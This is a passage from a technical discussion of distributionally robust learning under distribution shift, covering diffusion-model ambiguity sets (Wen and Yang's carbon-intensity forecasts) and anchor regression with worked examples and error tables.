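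The bound is much looser if losses vary within the groups. Suppose the model has a loss of 1.5 on a quarter of the nursing-home patients and on a tenth of the others, with the same group averages as before. The real loss after the shift is still 0.43, but the bound rises to 0.86, which is worse than the loss from predicting 50% for everybody. The bound rises because the adversary now puts extra weight on badly predicted patients wherever they live. To prevent this, the user must name the groups and let only their proportions change, as Hu and colleagues did in their experiments with reweighting.

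We also don't know how well the combined sets handle shifts that arise in deployment, because the experiments that motivate Birrell and Shen's theory concern attacks on classifiers.

### Sets drawn from a generative model

A generative model could restrict the adversary to realistic data without requiring anyone to specify the shift. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The adversary adjusts this network to generate data on which the predictor does badly, but the network must remain good at removing noise added to the real training data. The predictor then trains on the generated data, and the two steps alternate.

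The constraint limits the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual KL ball, so the generated distribution must keep covering the source but can add new data elsewhere. The constraint alone does little to keep those additions realistic. For example, a mixture of 90.5% source data and 9.5% patients aged minus 1,450 years has a divergence of only 0.1 in this direction. If the generated data are plausible, that is mainly because the network has learned to produce data like its training set.

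Wen and Yang tested the method on forecasts of the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity generated. They trained on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 datasets from other years and from Texas, Queensland and Britain. The table shows squared errors multiplied by 1,000 and each test set's Wasserstein distance from the training data. "Diffusion only" means extra training on generated data without an adversary.

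| Test data (distance) | Standard | Wasserstein | KL | Diffusion only | Diffusion with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California 2022 (0.02) | 18.3 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Britain 2021 (0.14) | 34.0 | 22.9 | 18.1 | 15.8 | 9.4 |
| Queensland 2023 (0.20) | 94.6 | 87.9 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 50.9 |
| Queensland 2021 (0.31) | 69.6 | 57.4 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 18.6 |
| Average of all 14 | 45.0 | 34.2 | 28.8 | 27.1 | 16.3 |

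Their method had the lowest error on every test set. Its advantage over standard training averaged 28.7, but it was already 13.6 in California in 2022, where there was hardly any shift. Every method except standard training started from a network that standard training had produced, so some of the gain may come from training that network further.

Comparing the last two columns comes closer to testing the adversary. Both methods had 30 rounds of extra training, but the adversarial version used 15 generated datasets while the other used one throughout, so using 15 ordinary generated datasets might have closed part of the gap.

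Wen and Yang ran and tuned the competing methods themselves, and the Wasserstein method they tested was an approximation based on adversarial examples. On average, it did worse than generating data without an adversary. They suggest that the approximation may be poor or that the Wasserstein ball may contain overly extreme distributions. Results from one forecasting task are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They also tuned every method on several validation datasets but don't say which regions the datasets came from. If some came from the test regions, the tuning used information about the shift.

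The worst case over this set has no known formula, so the method does not reduce to a familiar penalty. The theorems show that training approaches a point where small changes no longer help, but they do not bound the error in Queensland, the target.

### Directions from differences between sites

Anchor regression has a clearer account of where its directions come from. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assume that the training data include a variable $A$, the anchor, that causes differences within the data but that nothing else in the system influences. It could record the hospital, the year or the laboratory batch. Let $e_b=y-x^\top b$ be the error of a linear model with coefficients $b$, and let $P_Ae_b$ be the part of that error that a linear regression on the anchor predicts. Anchor regression solves

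$$\min_b\;\mathbb{E}\big[(e_b-P_Ae_b)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Ae_b)^2\big].$$

If the anchor is the hospital, $P_Ae_b$ is the average error at each hospital. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares, while a larger $\gamma$ penalizes models that predict too high at one hospital and too low at another. To compute the solution, one can multiply the differences between hospital averages by $\sqrt\gamma$ and then run least squares.

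They prove that this objective equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. In their linear causal model, the anchor pushes the features, the outcome and any hidden variables by amounts $MA$, where $M$ is an unknown matrix. The set contains every shift $v$ with

$$vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top,$$

which means that $v$ points in a direction in which the anchor moved the training data and is at most $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as the typical movement there. The set can reach very far in these directions without growing at all in others. Nobody needs to know $M$, because the differences between hospitals already reveal its effect on the errors.

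In one of their examples, $A$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and a hidden variable $H$ affects both the feature and the outcome:

$$X=A+H+\text{noise},\qquad Y=X+2H+\text{noise}.$$

$H$ and both noise terms are standard normal. The best coefficient is $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. It is 1.67 for least squares and 1.29 for $\gamma=5$, and it approaches 1, the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$, as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. The table gives the squared error when an outside force sets the value of $A$ in the equation for $X$.

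| Shift in $X$ | Least squares | Anchor, $\gamma=5$ | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

At a shift of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, the largest in the set for $\gamma=5$, anchor regression has the lowest possible worst-case error. Predicting with the causal effect gives the same error after any shift in $X$, but it is a poor choice if the shift is small.

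The robust method is again penalized regression, but its penalty is not a norm of the coefficients. If $H$ lowers the outcome, so that $Y=X-2H+\text{noise}$, the errors in the table stay the same but the coefficients become 0.33, 0.71 and 1. Here anchor regression increases the coefficient, while the lasso, ridge regression and the usual Wasserstein ball shrink it towards zero. With a coefficient of zero, the error at a shift of 5 is 28, twice that of least squares. A Wasserstein ball that holds outcomes fixed does not contain these shifts, because the outcome moves with the feature.

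Rothenhäusler and colleagues also describe a set of distributions over which ridge regression minimizes the worst-case squared error. If each feature gains independent measurement error at deployment, with mean zero and variance up to $\gamma$, the worst-case squared error is exactly the training error plus $\gamma\sum_kb_k^2$. The choice between ridge and anchor regression therefore depends on whether the clinic expects noisier instruments or larger versions of the differences already seen between sites.

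### When the direction is wrong

Anchor regression partly contradicts the claim that source data cannot reveal the direction of a shift, because it learns the directions from those data. This works only if the data come from more than one site or period, each record is labeled with its site or period, and future shifts resemble past differences.

This protection can increase the error if the shift goes in another direction. In the example, suppose $H$ rises by 2 and no outside force shifts $X$. The anchor never moved $H$ directly in training, so anchor regression's set of distributions doesn't include this shift. The squared error then increases with the amount of protection against shifts in $X$, from 10.3 for least squares to 15.8 for anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ and 21 for the causal effect.

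Such shifts may be common. When $H$ changes, so does the relation between $X$ and $Y$, and conditional shifts were the most frequent kind in the large tabular comparison. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that hidden variables like $H$ explain why ERM often matches methods designed for shifts. Features that do not cause the outcome can still carry information about these hidden variables. The paper cites an earlier study of 16 tabular datasets, in which models that used every available feature did better than models restricted to causal ones, both on data like the training data and after a shift.

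In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rose with the feature within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. Several methods designed for distribution shifts also got the sign wrong. The regression got it right when its inputs also included summary statistics of each environment's features, such as their mean and quantiles. These statistics are often easy to collect, since a clinic could compute them from unlabelled records at a new site.

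Adding a feature that is informative about the hidden variable improved the predictions further. In the anchor example, a clinic that could measure $H$ itself would fit $Y=X+2H$ by ordinary least squares. That model's squared error would be 1 after any shift in $X$ or $H$, compared with at least 3.22 for every model in the table.
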